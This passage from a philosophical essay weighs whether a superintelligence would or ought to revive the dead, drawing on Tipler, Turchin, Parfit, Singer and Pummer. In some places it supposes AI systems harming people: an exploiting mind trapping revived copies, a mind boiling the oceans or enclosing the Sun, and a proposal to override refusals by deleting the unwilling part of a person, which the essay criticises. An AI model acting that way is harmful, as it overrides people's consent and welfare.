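Without Tipler's cosmology, the first motive disappears, because a universe that doesn't collapse needs no steering. Curiosity remains a possible motive, but a mind could be curious without caring about people. Such a mind could simulate the farmer's village, learn what it wanted to know and switch everyone off, or run the plague a thousand times with small changes. A mind that wished to compensate people for their suffering would treat them well, but Tipler cannot derive that wish from physics.

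The failed cosmology also weakens the argument from cooperation. Tipler expected that any two minds could deal with each other an unlimited number of times, because nothing would permanently separate them. In an expanding universe, distant civilisations eventually lose contact for good. They would have much less reason to worry about how others might treat them in return, and the solar mind has no rivals to worry about.

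### Reasons to leave the dead alone

A humane mind that could revive people might still have good reasons not to, including the suffering that the process could involve. If the mind reconstructed people by simulating their lives, it would put them through their illnesses and bereavements again. Turchin admits that the simulation would have to trade accuracy against pain. In his example, a man spends a night with toothache and then decides whether to pay for an implant. The mind could simulate the night to find out what he decides, or skip it and choose the decision at random. If it skipped too many such experiences, it would end up with a different man. This problem would not arise for someone with a well-preserved brain, because the mind would not need to re-enact their life.

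Some people would not want to return. Turchin thinks a superintelligence could solve most of the problems that lead people to suicide, and he may be right about unrequited love or treatable pain. For the remaining cases, he suggests dividing the person into one personality that wants to live and another that wants to die, and switching off the second. That seems closer to getting rid of the person who refused than to respecting the refusal. A humane superintelligence would do better to leave dead anyone who had clearly refused revival, and to revive the others, most of whom never considered the question, in a way that still let them refuse.

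The living might object too. About 109 billion people have died, so if they all returned they would outnumber the living by nearly 14 to one. They would bring their own languages and religions, and in a democracy they could vote the present population out of power. People who remarried after being widowed might not want all their spouses back at once. These are good reasons to bring people back slowly, perhaps a generation at a time, and to give them places of their own, but not to leave them dead for ever, at least if the superintelligence has room for them.

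### Making new people instead

Another objection, which Turchin says he has often heard, is that the mind could use the same resources to create new, happy people. Simulating the past would add to the suffering in the world and take a great deal of computing power. The people it brought back would be badly suited to their new world, and rehabilitating them would take still more resources, whereas new people could be healthy and at home from the start.

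Turchin replies that we do not treat the sick as replaceable. Creating an embryo and paying a surrogate mother would often cost less than looking after someone who is terminally ill, but no decent society would let the patient die and create a baby instead. He explains this partly by the bonds between parents, spouses, children and friends. Fedorov likewise said that one can replace a citizen but not a loved relative.

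The comparison works well for frozen patients if their brains are intact, since they are more like people in a coma than people not yet conceived. It works less well for the farmer. The sick exist, and they can suffer from neglect and ask for help. The two sides disagree about whether the dead have a similar claim, so how we treat the sick cannot settle the question. Affection cannot settle it either, because nobody now alive remembers the farmer.

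Philosophers' theories about the value of future lives have different implications for revival. On the total view, the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing, whoever has it. A mind that held this view would revive someone only if it could not produce more wellbeing with the same resources. The extra resources needed for revival might matter little over a long life. Suppose that reviving and rehabilitating a person takes three units of resources, creating a new one takes one unit, and either then needs one unit a year. Over a thousand years, the revived person would use 1,003 units and the new one 1,001.

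However, the mind could also create beings other than humans. If it could design one that was as happy as a human but ran on one watt, it could support a hundred of them with the power that one human body uses. A mind that aimed only to maximize total happiness would make those beings rather than revive anybody. Even if humans needed only a tiny share of its resources, the new beings would produce more happiness with that share. It would replace living humans for the same reason. Such a mind might be benevolent in some sense, but it would not be humane, because it would value people only for the wellbeing they contained.

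Person-affecting views hold that an outcome can be better only if it is better for somebody. On the usual version, failing to create a happy person is not bad, because nobody misses out. The objection is then much weaker, since the mind has no reason to prefer new people. Whether it has a reason to revive the dead depends on whose interests count. A view that counts only people alive at the time of the choice excludes the farmer, but one that counts everyone whose existence doesn't depend on the choice includes him, because he lived in the fourteenth century whatever the solar mind decides.

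Neither view helps the case for revival if the mind can make only a likeness of the farmer, because the likeness would be a new person who spoke Middle English. On the total view, the mind would have to weigh creating him against creating any other possible person. On a person-affecting view, nobody would lose anything if the mind did not create him. So the reply to the replacement objection works only if revival brings back the person who died. The reply is therefore stronger for people whose brains survive than for almost everyone else.

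### Whether waking up would be good news

Someone deciding whether to have their brain preserved might find this reassuring. Reviving a person takes some effort, so perhaps only a society that cared about people would do it. If so, anyone who was revived would probably wake among those who wished them well.

We can test this inference with invented numbers. Suppose there are three possible futures. In the caring one, a superintelligence wants to help people, in the indifferent one it has no interest in them, and in the exploiting one it wants to use them.

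| Future | Chance that it happens | Chance that it revives you | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | 30% | 90% | 27% |
| Indifferent | 60% | 1% | 0.6% |
| Exploiting | 10% | 20% | 2% |

The total chance of waking is 29.6 percent, and 91 percent of that comes from the caring future. Waking up would therefore be very good news, because it would raise the probability of a caring future from 30 percent to 91 percent. It would nearly rule out the indifferent future, where hardly anyone would bother to wake you, but would do much less to rule out the exploiting one. If revival were as likely in the exploiting future as in the caring one, the chance that you had woken in the caring future would fall to 74 percent.

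It would fall much further if an exploiting mind made many copies of you. With a thousand copies in that future and one in the caring future, about 99 percent of the expected awakenings would be bad ones. Turchin proposes that benevolent AIs could respond by making far more copies of the same minds, so that someone in a hostile AI's power would probably turn out to be one of the rescued copies. He concedes that the idea is controversial and needs work. Its main defect is that making happy copies doesn't release anyone from the hostile AI's computers.

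Story (2022), in *Cryonics: The Trap Objection*, argues that preservation is therefore not a bet with nothing to lose. A person is in a trap, in his sense, when their life has permanently stopped being worth living and they can no longer choose to end it. He thinks that people with late-stage Alzheimer's disease are often in this position already. He describes four ways in which a revived person could end up there:

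- The preservation process causes severe and irreversible dementia, and advanced medicine keeps the patient alive for centuries.
- The patient cannot adjust to an utterly strange society, which forbids suicide and is able to prevent it.
- Future researchers find the patient a valuable specimen and study them by barbaric methods.
- A company uploads the patient to a virtual world that makes money from its inhabitants and runs a thousand times faster than normal, so that 50 years of misery feel like 50,000.

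Story doesn't know how likely any of these is. People who run cryonics organisations may promise never to revive anyone into a trap, but they will probably be dead before revival is possible. He concludes that choosing death is arguably safer than choosing preservation.

The worse the trap would be, the more a small risk of it matters. Suppose a good revival brought 10,000 happy years and a trap brought 50,000 years that were each as bad as a happy year is good. Preservation would then be worth choosing only if the good outcome were more than five times as likely as the trap. If every awakening in the exploiting future counts as a trap, the good outcome is 13.5 times as likely on the table's figures. If revival were as likely in the exploiting future as in the caring one, the good outcome would be only three times as likely. Nobody knows the true figures, so Story is right that preservation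 is not obviously a good bet, but he doesn't show that it is a bad one.

Refusing preservation also carries some risk. If a mind could really bring people back from their messages and recordings, it could trap someone whose body had burned long ago. Turchin warns that people who refuse revival for fear of an evil AI only raise the relative chance that an evil AI will revive them, because a kind one would respect the refusal. On the figures in the table, refusing would remove the 27 percent chance of waking in a caring future, so most people who woke anyway would be in the exploiting one. But the chance of waking there would stay at 2 percent.

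Two of Story's traps, the dementia and the strange society, could occur even in a well-meaning society. A humane superintelligence should be better at avoiding them than the people Story imagines. It could check a damaged brain before waking the patient and introduce the new world gradually. Tipler describes people blind from birth who gained their sight as adults and found seeing painful and exhausting. A week after his operation, one man had to touch an orange before he could say it was round. Many such patients learn to read after several years, and Tipler expects a powerful mind to guide people through such changes far better than doctors can.

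Yet a kind mind might keep the people it revives from leaving. Tipler's Omega Point tries to rid the people it revives of evil, and it might never give up on someone who resisted for ever. Tipler calls that person's situation Hell and regards it as a testimony to infinite love, though he adds that even there people would enjoy any pleasures that did not interfere with their reform. A humane mind could avoid this by letting anyone it revived die again if they wanted to. People who choose preservation today can ask for this in writing, but they can't make a future mind honour the request.

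## Whether the dead would gain anything from being revived

Someone who asks in writing to be allowed to die again assumes that the person who wakes will be the one who wrote the request, and that being alive could be good or bad for them. Philosophers dispute both assumptions. The second premise of the argument for revival also relies on the unargued assumption that the dead have lost something a powerful mind could give back.

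### Epicurus and Nagel

Epicurus, in *Letter to Menoeceus*, urges his reader to get used to the belief that "death is nothing to us", because good and evil require awareness and the dead have none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) fills in the steps he left out, which run roughly as follows:

1. Only pleasant experiences are good for a person in themselves, and only painful ones are bad.
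2. Anything else is good or bad for a person only if it makes them have such experiences.
3. Being dead is not an experience.
4. Being dead doesn't make anyone have experiences, because the dead no longer exist.
5. So being dead is neither good nor bad for the person who has died.

The argument is about being dead, not dying, which can hurt. The fever was bad for the farmer of 1340 while it lasted, but on this view, being dead ever since has not harmed him.

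The usual reply is that something can be bad for us because it keeps good things from us. In *Death*, Nagel (1970) imagines an intelligent man whose brain injury leaves him with the mind of a contented baby. He doesn't mind his condition, but we still think something terrible has happened to him, because we compare him with the man he was and could have gone on being. Nagel thinks death is bad in the same way, because it takes away the life a person would otherwise have had.

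By the same comparison, revival can benefit the dead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman, Hilda, who dies painlessly at 25. Had she lived, she would have had 25 more good years and then five years of suffering. Her death was bad for her because her life as a whole would have been better with those 30 years in it. If a superintelligence revived her and gave her 30 similar years, it would make up for the years she lost. If it gave her a thousand happy years, she would be far better off than if she had never died. But if only misery awaited her, it would be better for her to stay dead.

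Nagel also thought that if doctors could suspend someone's life for three hundred years by freezing them, the person would experience only a sudden change of scene. They might lose their family, friends and language, but they would still have the basic advantage of more life. He uses "death" to mean a permanent end, so whether a frozen patient with an intact brain had suffered this misfortune would depend on whether the solar mind woke them. If it did, their life would only have had a long gap in it.

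It is harder to say how much the farmer lost. Nagel points out that blindness is no misfortune for a mole, and he wonders whether missing out on something is a misfortune if it was never really possible. Nobody in 1340 could have lived for another seven centuries, so perhaps the farmer lost only a few decades to the fever. But if a mind could bring him back, a much longer life would have become possible for him, and he would miss out on it if the mind did nothing.

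An Epicurean can also call revival a benefit because, by the second step, anything that gives a person pleasant experiences is good for them, and revival could do that. So an Epicurean can say that waking Hilda would be good for her, although leaving her dead would not be bad for her. Epicurus might not have been enthusiastic. He thought that understanding death cures the longing for immortality, and that wise people want the most pleasant life rather than the longest, just as they choose the nicest food rather than the biggest helping. But people can still benefit from a revival they never longed for.

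The two views differ over whether revival would be mercy. Aquinas thought of mercy as help for someone who is unhappy. Epicureans think the dead are not unhappy, so for them revival would be more like an unexpected gift. A mind that thought this way would have much the same reason to create someone new as to revive someone who had died. Nagel thinks that it makes no sense to pity a corpse, but that we can pity the man who lost his life. On his view, a mind that revived the man out of pity would be showing him mercy.

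### Whether the dead have interests now

Even if revival would be good for people once they woke, it is unclear how they could have an interest in it while dead. George Pitcher argued in a 1984 article that the interest belongs to the person as they were when alive. His example was the philosopher George Berkeley, whose son William died at 14. If William had a condition that made his early death certain, then Berkeley had the misfortune of having a son who would die young, whether or not he knew it. This would have been true even if Berkeley had died before William.

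Most defenders of this idea appeal to people's desires. In *Posthumous Harm*, Heathwood (2026) gives the example of Zed, who wants to be cremated but is buried instead. Zed never finds out, but he doesn't get what he wanted, and on this account that was bad for him while he was alive and wanted to be cremated. Likewise, if a woman pays for brain preservation because she wants to live again, a superintelligence that later throws her brain away frustrates a desire she had in her last years.

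Heathwood argues that this would not require the superintelligence to change the past. In his example, Mia announces that she is smoking her last cigarette. If she smokes another in five years, that will make her announcement false, but it won't cause anything to happen today. Joel Feinberg first tried a different solution, in which a person's interests survive them and can themselves be harmed. By 1984 he had abandoned it because it treated each interest as if it were "a little person in its own right", and he accepted Pitcher's view instead.

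The philosopher Michael Hauskeller rejects that view in *George Pitcher on the Misfortunes of the Dead* (2017). He thinks we can wrong the dead, for example by breaking a promise to them, but can't harm them. He compares wronging people to remembering them, which we can still do when they are gone, and harming them to kicking them, which we can't. He also argues that on Pitcher's view it would never be settled whether someone's life had gone well. If a philosopher longs for lasting fame and his masterpiece burns after his death, his life has gone badly. If someone finds a copy two centuries later and he becomes famous, his life went well after all, but that changes again if everyone forgets him.

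This is a good objection to the idea that fame could benefit a dead man, but it doesn't count against revival, because a revived man would be alive and others could benefit or harm him directly. Hauskeller would still deny that a mind harms the dead by leaving them dead. On his view, the woman who paid for preservation might have a complaint against the company that promised to look after her, but not one based on harm.

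On Pitcher's account, different people also have different interests. The woman wanted to be revived, so the mind would frustrate her desire by doing nothing. Someone who wanted to stay dead would have an interest in not being revived. The farmer never thought about revival, though he presumably wanted to live longer and see his children grow up. If he has an interest in revival, it comes from those ordinary wishes or from the life he missed.

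### Three ways of coming back

Revival benefits the dead only if the person who wakes is the one who died, or close enough that the difference doesn't matter. A superintelligence might attempt revival in three main ways. It could thaw and repair the original brain. It could scan the brain, destroying it in the process, and run an upload. Or, if it had only some letters and a DNA sample, it could make a person who fits them and invent the rest.

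Whether the dead would gain anything from being revived depends partly on what people are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three main views. Animalists say we are human animals, and most of them think we last as long as the same animal does. Others say we are minds. A third group says we are self-aware beings, and usually adds that we continue through our memories, character and other psychological features. These views already conflict over hospital patients whose upper brain has died but whose brainstem still works, because the animal is alive but the mind is gone.

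A repaired brain has the best claim to be the original person, but even that is not certain. A frozen embryo starts growing again when warmed because it never lost the ability to live. Today's frozen patients would need extensive repairs first, so an animalist may regard them as corpses. Some animalists think a person continues to exist as a corpse while the corpse stays in good condition, so they could accept that someone with a repaired body was the same person. They would find this harder to accept if the clinic had kept only the head, since a brain on its own is probably not an animal.

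An animalist would say that an upload is not the person who died, because a program is not an animal. Someone who thinks we continue through our memories and character can accept that it is, but would face a problem if the superintelligence ran two uploads from the same scan. The two would soon have different thoughts and be different people. Hilda could not be both of them, and neither would have a better claim to be her.

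Derek Parfit thought cases like this showed that identity is not what matters. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagines a surgeon who transplants each half of a man's brain into a different body. Both patients wake up with his memories and character. If only one half had survived, we would say that the man had survived. It would be odd to call the operation as bad as death merely because the other half survived too. But one man can't be two men, so Parfit concludes that the man should care less about identity than about his psychological links to the people who wake, such as memories that come from his experiences and shared intentions and character. Parfit allowed these links to have an unusual cause, so on his view two uploads could each preserve what mattered about Hilda.

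Someone who distrusts uploads could accept everything Parfit says about the surgeon and still think that Hilda died when the scanner took her brain apart. In Parfit's example, both bodies receive living tissue from the man's brain, which may be why it seems so natural to say that he would survive with just one half. A scan, by contrast, preserves only the brain's pattern.

On Parfit's view, a dead man would gain less from being reconstructed from his letters and DNA. If he wrote about his wedding and the new man remembers it, the memory comes indirectly from the real event. But if the advanced mind has to invent a memory of the wedding night, nothing connects that memory to the dead man. Adding his DNA doesn't solve the problem, since identical twins have nearly the same DNA and are still two people. The psychological links Parfit describes come in degrees, so a reconstruction based on a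 huge archive might preserve a little of what mattered, while one based on a bundle of letters would preserve almost nothing.

Turchin is more hopeful. In *You Only Live Twice*, he suggests that a copy is me if I couldn't tell from the inside whether I was the copy or the original, even if I could compare the two. He thinks that if there is no soul, some theory on which a copy can be the same person is probably true. But an animalist can deny that souls exist and still think that a copy of an animal is a different animal. A reconstructed farmer might feel certain of who he was but would still fail Turchin's test if a comparison could reveal that most of his memories were invented.

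| View | Repaired brain | Upload from a scan | Person made from letters and DNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| We are animals | Probably a benefit if the body is kept, doubtful if only the head is | No benefit | No benefit |
| We are minds | A benefit if the same mind starts again | Disputed | No benefit |
| We continue through memory and character | A benefit | A benefit if there is only one upload | No benefit unless the records are almost complete |
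| Parfit: identity is not what matters | A benefit | A benefit, even with several uploads | A slight benefit at most |
| Turchin: an indistinguishable copy is me | A benefit | A benefit if the scan is good enough | A benefit only if the likeness is extremely close |

So a well-preserved patient has something to gain from revival on nearly every view, while the farmer would gain on hardly any. The new man might have a wonderful life, and the farmer's wife, if she could be brought back, might be delighted to see him, but the farmer himself would not be there to enjoy it.

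### Asking people who cannot answer

Nobody can ask the dead whether they want to live again without reviving them first, and by then it would be too late for anyone who had refused revival. For people who never considered the question, a superintelligence could assume a wish to live, as a doctor does with an unconscious stranger. The assumption is riskier when the stranger will wake up seven centuries later, possibly in a computer. The farmer, for example, probably hoped that God would raise him from the dead, but he might have mistaken a machine that did so for the Devil.

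Someone who would be happy to appear on screen after death might still not want to live again. Burkett (2026), in *Does AI-Resurrection Harm the Dead?*, discusses a film that uses AI to recreate the actor Val Kilmer, who died in 2025 before he could shoot any scenes. His family said that he had really wanted to take part, so the film seems to respect his wishes, though reviving him might not.

People also change their minds. Burkett imagines someone who has wanted all his life to be cremated but, in his last five minutes, wants to be buried. A wish to be revived could be just as unstable, since a dying person may be terrified or exhausted. One solution is to count only the wishes that a person still has when the mind decides whether to revive them. But the dead have no wishes, so the mind could then ignore every request and every refusal.

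Heathwood discusses a better solution that starts with an example from Richard Brandt. A six-year-old boy wants to ride a roller coaster on his fiftieth birthday. If he has lost interest by then, nobody needs to make him ride it, because he presumably wanted to go only if he would still feel like it. But nobody wants to be cremated only if they still want it once they are dead. A refusal of revival is similar, because the person means it to apply after they have died.

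Heathwood doubts that this settles everything. If the boy had insisted that he must ride the roller coaster even if he no longer wanted to, it would still seem silly to say that he was missing out at 50. A mind deciding whether to revive someone should therefore give more weight to a refusal she repeated in old age than to one she made at 20 and forgot.

Turchin proposes splitting reluctant people in two and keeping only the part that wants to live. The proposal relies on the fact that most of us have conflicting desires, but the same reasoning would let others override almost any refusal. A patient who refuses an operation may well partly want it, but that doesn't entitle her surgeon to operate. The part Turchin would keep might also have lost so much of the original person's character that, on Parfit's view, little of what mattered would survive.

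Turchin offers a more respectful option for people who would not want to be simulated. When an advanced mind re-ran history, it could use figures without minds to play their parts in other people's lives. He adds that the advanced mind probably shouldn't take a refusal literally if the person refused only out of fear of an evil AI. But that fear is a good reason to refuse, and the person may have no way of knowing that the mind offering to revive her is kind.

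If the mind had to reconstruct a person, it could run only versions that wanted to return. Suppose a thousand possible versions of a dead farmer fitted the records, and 900 of them would have refused revival. The mind could choose from the other hundred. Whoever woke up would then be glad to be alive, but that would not be evidence of what the dead farmer wanted.

### A life that nobody can judge in advance

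Even people who ask for revival may not know what they are agreeing to. Story argues that living in the distant future would probably be a transformative experience, one that teaches you what something is like and changes what you care about. Having a first child is the standard example. Someone who wants to travel the world can't easily judge parenthood by that goal, because having a baby may change it. Similarly, a person living in 400 BCE couldn't have said whether life in the United States today would be good for them.

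Story argues that we can't confidently count revival as a benefit before it happens, though he doesn't claim that the future would be unpleasant. He allows that someone could still rationally choose revival to find out what the future is like, which is apparently a common motive among people who sign up for cryonics.

A superintelligence would be better placed than the patient to judge whether revival would benefit them. It would know what life was like in its own time, and once it had revived a few people it could see how they got on. But it would still have to decide which preferences to use. If a revived farmer woke up horrified and was delighted ten years later, he might have discovered a better life, or he might have adapted to whatever he was given. The superintelligence would need to make sure it hadn't produced his delight by altering him.

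The farmer may also have lost the things he wanted to live for. He wanted to bring in the harvest and see his children married, but those chances passed centuries ago. Bernard Williams thought endless life could be desirable for a person only if they clearly remained the same person and the life suited their current aims. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, though, people can welcome new interests and projects, especially if the change is gradual. A mind that wanted to help could revive the farmer's family with him, give him a field to farm, and introduce other things only when he became curious about them.

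Being free to die again doesn't guarantee that people who stay alive are glad they were revived. Story notes that suicide isn't always easy, and some people might be deeply miserable and still unwilling to go through with it.

### Going through it all again

For most of history, nearly half of all children died before they grew up, so reconstructing everyone by re-running history would put tens of billions of children through fatal illnesses and accidents again.

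The mind could avoid this by assembling people directly, without simulating their pasts. But a critic quoted by Turchin objects that most people made this way could never have existed. They would have memories that contradicted each other, characters that didn't fit their experiences, and skills they had never practised. To get a believable farmer, the mind might have to simulate him growing up on a farm, and the critic adds that most past lives were pretty miserable.

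Turchin would have the mind skip only moments as bad as burning to death, which most people never experience, so that their identities would not change. But nearly all ordinary suffering would remain, including hunger, toothache and the death of a child.

Even skipping a painful moment might not spare anyone the pain, because the mind would still have to calculate the moment's effects. To find out exactly how a night of agony changed someone, a computer might have to work through everything that happened in his brain, and he might then feel the agony anyway. If the computer could get the right answer without anyone feeling anything, it could do the same for the rest of his life. Turchin accepts that the simulation would then be unnecessary.

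Whether the re-run could be justified also depends on whether the simulated people are the same people who died. If the simulated farmer is the man who died in 1340, he goes through forty hard years twice and then perhaps gets thousands of good ones. He might think that was worth it, though nobody could ask him beforehand. If he is somebody else, the superintelligence has made a new man suffer the farmer's life, including the fever, and the farmer gains nothing. Waking the new man afterwards and treating him well would then be compensation for what the superintelligence had done to him.

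## Whether help that costs almost nothing is a duty

A well-preserved patient would probably gain from being revived, but that alone doesn't mean anyone owes it to them. Almost everybody would gain from a gift of $100, but hardly anybody has a duty to give one. Philosophers who think we must help strangers usually point to how badly the stranger needs help and how little the helper would lose. The duty of easy rescue is the duty to save someone from serious harm when the rescuer would lose very little by it. A superintelligence seems an ideal candidate for this duty because it would lose very little by helping humans, but much of what people hope for from such a mind isn't rescue.

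### Killing and failing to save

If an AI boils the oceans to cool its computers, it kills the people living on the planet. If it leaves the oceans alone, it is only keeping the ordinary duty not to kill, assuming duties bind such a mind at all. It isn't rescuing anyone, just as a driver doesn't rescue the pedestrians he steers around.

The size of the sacrifice matters much less to the duty not to kill than to the duty to rescue. You don't usually have to die to save a stranger, so a duty to rescue lapses when the sacrifice gets too large. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* gives the case of someone who can stay alive only by intentionally killing an innocent person. If that killing is wrong, they have to accept their own death. Some philosophers are more lenient about deaths that an agent foresees but doesn't intend, such as those of civilians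 who live beside a bombed arms factory. Even so, the agent needs a very good reason to cause them, and keeping computers cooler would not be good enough. So an AI should spare eight billion people even if it would lose a tenth of its future by doing so. The true figure may be a billionth, but that makes little difference to this duty.

Libertarians such as Jan Narveson hold that morality never requires us to benefit others, even when helping would take no effort, but still forbids us to harm them.

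Some cases are harder to classify. A mind that surrounded the Sun with collectors could leave people on Earth to freeze or starve in the dark without touching anyone. This counts as harming them, because it resembles damming a river above a village that drinks from it. But around 60 million people die each year, nearly all from causes that no AI created, so a mind that cured ageing would be rescuing people from something it hadn't caused.

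An advanced mind could either destroy people in cryonic storage or fail to rescue them. If its industry wrecks the warehouse, or kills the staff who top up the liquid nitrogen, it destroys patients who may not be dead by Merkle's criterion. If it merely leaves them in their tanks, it fails to rescue them. But it would have a stronger duty to revive them if it had taken over every laboratory and power station, and human doctors would otherwise have learned to revive them in another 300 years. Similarly, a man who locks the gate to a pond so that nobody else can get in has a stronger duty than a passer-by to pull out a child who is drowning in it.

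An AI would also owe something to anyone it had already harmed. If it ruined the planet and then offered people a shelter, it would be returning a small part of what it took from them.

The farmer of 1340 has no claim of this kind, so anything the mind owes him must be a duty of rescue.

### A child in a pond and a brain in a tank

The best-known argument for such a duty comes from the philosopher Peter Singer, who was writing about nine million refugees from East Bengal. Anyone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning in it ought to wade in, although it will muddy their clothes. Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, offers two principles that would explain why:

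- **The strong principle.** We ought to prevent something bad whenever we can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance.
- **The weak principle.** We ought to prevent something very bad whenever we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant.

Under the strong principle, a well-off person would have to keep giving until another gift would cause as much suffering at home as it relieved abroad. The weak principle lets people stop sooner. Singer thinks the strong one is correct and included the weak one because he thought hardly anyone could deny it. He concludes from both that giving money to famine relief instead of buying clothes we don't need is a duty, not charity.

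T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) contains a similar principle of rescue. It holds that if you can prevent something very bad, or relieve someone's dire plight, by making a slight or even moderate sacrifice, it would be wrong not to. Scanlon tests a principle by asking whether anyone could reasonably reject it, comparing the complaints of those who would have to make sacrifices with the complaints of those who would go without help. He also counts what a rescuer has already given, so nobody has to keep making slight sacrifices without end.

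Suppose that Hilda, who died painlessly at 25, had asked for her brain to be preserved, and that technicians preserved it well. The solar mind can revive her with a trillionth of its resources. For a person with $100,000, a trillionth is a hundred-thousandth of a cent, so the premise about cost is even easier to meet here than in the pond case. The premise about ability is also met, provided that her brain still holds the information that made her who she was.

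Critics of Singer often say that giving to famine relief differs from saving the child in the pond. The child is nearby and identifiable, and nobody else is there to help, whereas a donor helps an unidentified stranger far away whom many others could also help. Singer replies that distance makes no moral difference and that other people's inaction doesn't reduce our own obligations. Hilda is like the child in being identifiable and having only one possible rescuer, since her name is on the tank and nobody but the mind can wake her. She may have died centuries ago, but if distance in space doesn't excuse us from helping, it is hard to see why distance in time would.

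The premise that something very bad is about to happen is less certain. The child will die in a minute or two, while Hilda's heart stopped long ago. On Nagel's view, the mind can still prevent something very bad by making sure that her death isn't permanent, though an Epicurean would disagree. It also isn't obvious that she is in a "plight", since she feels no pain or fear.

Supporters of cryonics answer by comparing her with an unconscious patient. Cron (2014), *Is Cryonics an Ethical Means of Life Extension?*, opens with a statement of this argument. It is wrong to stop caring for an unconscious person who can still be rescued, which is why ambulances take such people to hospital and intensive care units look after them for weeks. A patient under anaesthetic isn't suffering either, but that wouldn't excuse a surgeon who left halfway through the operation.

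So either of Singer's principles would probably oblige the mind to revive Hilda. They don't oblige it to revive the farmer, because it could only make a man who fits the parish records. That wouldn't save the farmer, just as creating a lookalike wouldn't save a drowning child.

The weak principle has a loophole that a superintelligence could use. In a postscript, Singer accepts the philosopher John Arthur's point that people could call almost anything morally significant, including fashionable clothes. Singer concludes that the weak principle makes the duty too easy to avoid. A mind that thought every scrap of energy mattered could likewise say that it had nothing insignificant to give up. That excuse would fail under the strong principle, because the mind would have to show that the energy mattered about as much as Hilda's life.

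### A trillion small bills

If the mind must revive Hilda because doing so would take only a trillionth of its resources, then it seems it must also revive anyone else whose revival would take the same amount. Reviving a trillion such people would leave it with nothing.

How soon this happens depends on how much energy it actually takes. A trillionth of the Sun's output is about 380 terawatts, or 19 times what human industry now uses. That is a lot of power for one patient, since a living body needs only 100 watts.

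| People | Share of the Sun's output at a trillionth each | Share at 100 watts each |
|---|---|---|
| 500 in cold storage | 1 in 2 billion | 1 in 7.6 billion trillion |
| 8 billion alive now | 0.8% | 1 in 480 trillion |
| 109 billion who have died | 10.9% | 1 in 35 trillion |
| 1 trillion | All of it | 1 in 3.8 trillion |

At the higher figure, reviving everyone who has ever died would take about a ninth of the mind's resources. At the lower figure, the mind could support a trillion people with a tiny fraction of them. Nobody knows what repairing a brain would take, but the mind would repair each brain only once, while it would have to supply the 100 watts continuously.

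The number of claims could reach a trillion. A population of eight billion that grew by 1 percent a year would pass that in about 485 years. If animals count, the total would get there much sooner, because people kill roughly 80 billion land animals for food every year. If the mind owed something to every candidate who might have been the farmer, it would face 10³⁰ claims in his case alone, though most of those candidates never lived and have nothing to be rescued from.

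Philosophers have thought about sums like these because people in rich countries already face them. After someone gives enough to save one child, there is always another. Timmerman (2015), in *Sometimes there is nothing wrong with letting a child drown*, argues that Singer's example seems so clear because we picture it happening once. In his alternative, hackers are taking $200 from Unlucky Lisa's bank account every five minutes and will continue until she walks into the bank. A small child is drowning in each of the hundreds of shallow ponds between her office and the bank. Saving each child takes her five minutes, and once she enters the bank, all the remaining children will drown. The same thing happens every day for the rest of her life.

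If Lisa spends eight hours at the ponds, she saves 96 children and loses $19,200. Under the strong principle, she has to go on until she can barely afford a small flat and healthy food. She has to give up her house, car and books, and is never allowed to save up to replace them, because each new $200 could save another child. Timmerman thinks Lisa must rescue a great many children, but that at least once in the next 80 years she may stop early enough to afford a trip to the theatre, and even one permissible trip would make the principle false.

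Singer wanted to show that ordinary readers already accept his principle, but most of them would let Lisa see a play while children are drowning. Some people will insist that she must never go, and Timmerman doesn't expect to persuade anyone who believes we must always produce the most good. If somebody replies that our reactions to such strange stories are unreliable, the same doubt applies to our reaction to the child in the pond.

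The philosopher Theron Pummer reaches a similar view in *When can you refuse to rescue?*, an essay for Oxford University Press. He imagines a button that throws a lifebuoy to a stranger drowning thousands of miles away, and he thinks you have to press it even at a significant sacrifice. But suppose that every hour, for the rest of your life, another stranger needs you to press it, and each press takes a little more money or time. At $10 a press, you would spend $87,600 a year, more than most people earn. Pummer thinks you don't have to press it every time, because the total sacrifice would be enormous, but you do have to make a significant one over your life. For illustration, he supposes it might be 10 percent of your lifetime money and time. You wouldn't have to give it all at the start, and you could decline a particular rescue if you reasonably expected to have done enough by the end.

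### Limits made for human lives

Such limits protect people from losing their whole lives to the needs of others. Pummer writes that a person who helped at every opportunity would sacrifice wellbeing, freedom, relationships and personal projects. Bernard Williams had earlier objected to theories that require people to treat the commitments that define them as no more important than anyone else's.

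A superintelligence has much less need of this protection. Lisa can't be at the ponds and the theatre at once, but the solar mind could revive Hilda while carrying on with everything else. It doesn't get tired, and it may not have any wellbeing to lose. It probably does have projects, and there is no obvious reason why only humans should be allowed to favour their own. But losing a trillionth of its resources would hardly ever stop it from completing one. Reviving all 109 billion of the dead at a trillionth each would take about 11 percent of its resources, much like a person giving away 11 percent of their income who can still afford a house, a car and regular trips to the theatre.

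If the mind, like a human, had to devote only 10 percent of its resources to rescue, and each revival took a trillionth of its resources, it could revive 100 billion people, more than nine-tenths of everyone who has died. It would have to refuse the remaining nine billion. Pummer also thinks that people with plenty can be required to make greater sacrifices than people with little, so a tenth is probably too low for a mind that owns a star.

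A critic could say that this argument relies on intuitions about ponds and buttons that we formed by living among other humans. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Pummer's *The Rules of Rescue* notes that his explanations are of limited value to anyone who doesn't share his intuitions. This is a reason to be cautious about where the mind's duty stops, but only a weak reason to doubt that the duty covers the first few hundred patients, because nearly everybody shares the intuition about a single easy rescue.

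Other proposed limits on the duty to help don't depend on what the helper would lose, and they work less well for a mind with so many resources. On one view, nobody has to improve a situation that is already good enough. Once the mind had made eight billion people safe and comfortable, it could stop and leave Hilda in her tank. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that this view would excuse someone from doing more good even when they only had to push a button.

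Liam Murphy, a legal philosopher, argues that each of us has to do only as much as we would have to do if everybody did their part. Someone who gives their share to charity doesn't have to give more because the neighbours give nothing. Critics object that, on this view, if two people could save a life by paying $10 each and one refuses, the other has no duty to pay the full $20. Murphy's limit doesn't reduce what the solar mind would have to do, because it has no neighbours who could revive people and its fair share is therefore all of the work.

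### If it revives one, must it revive them all?

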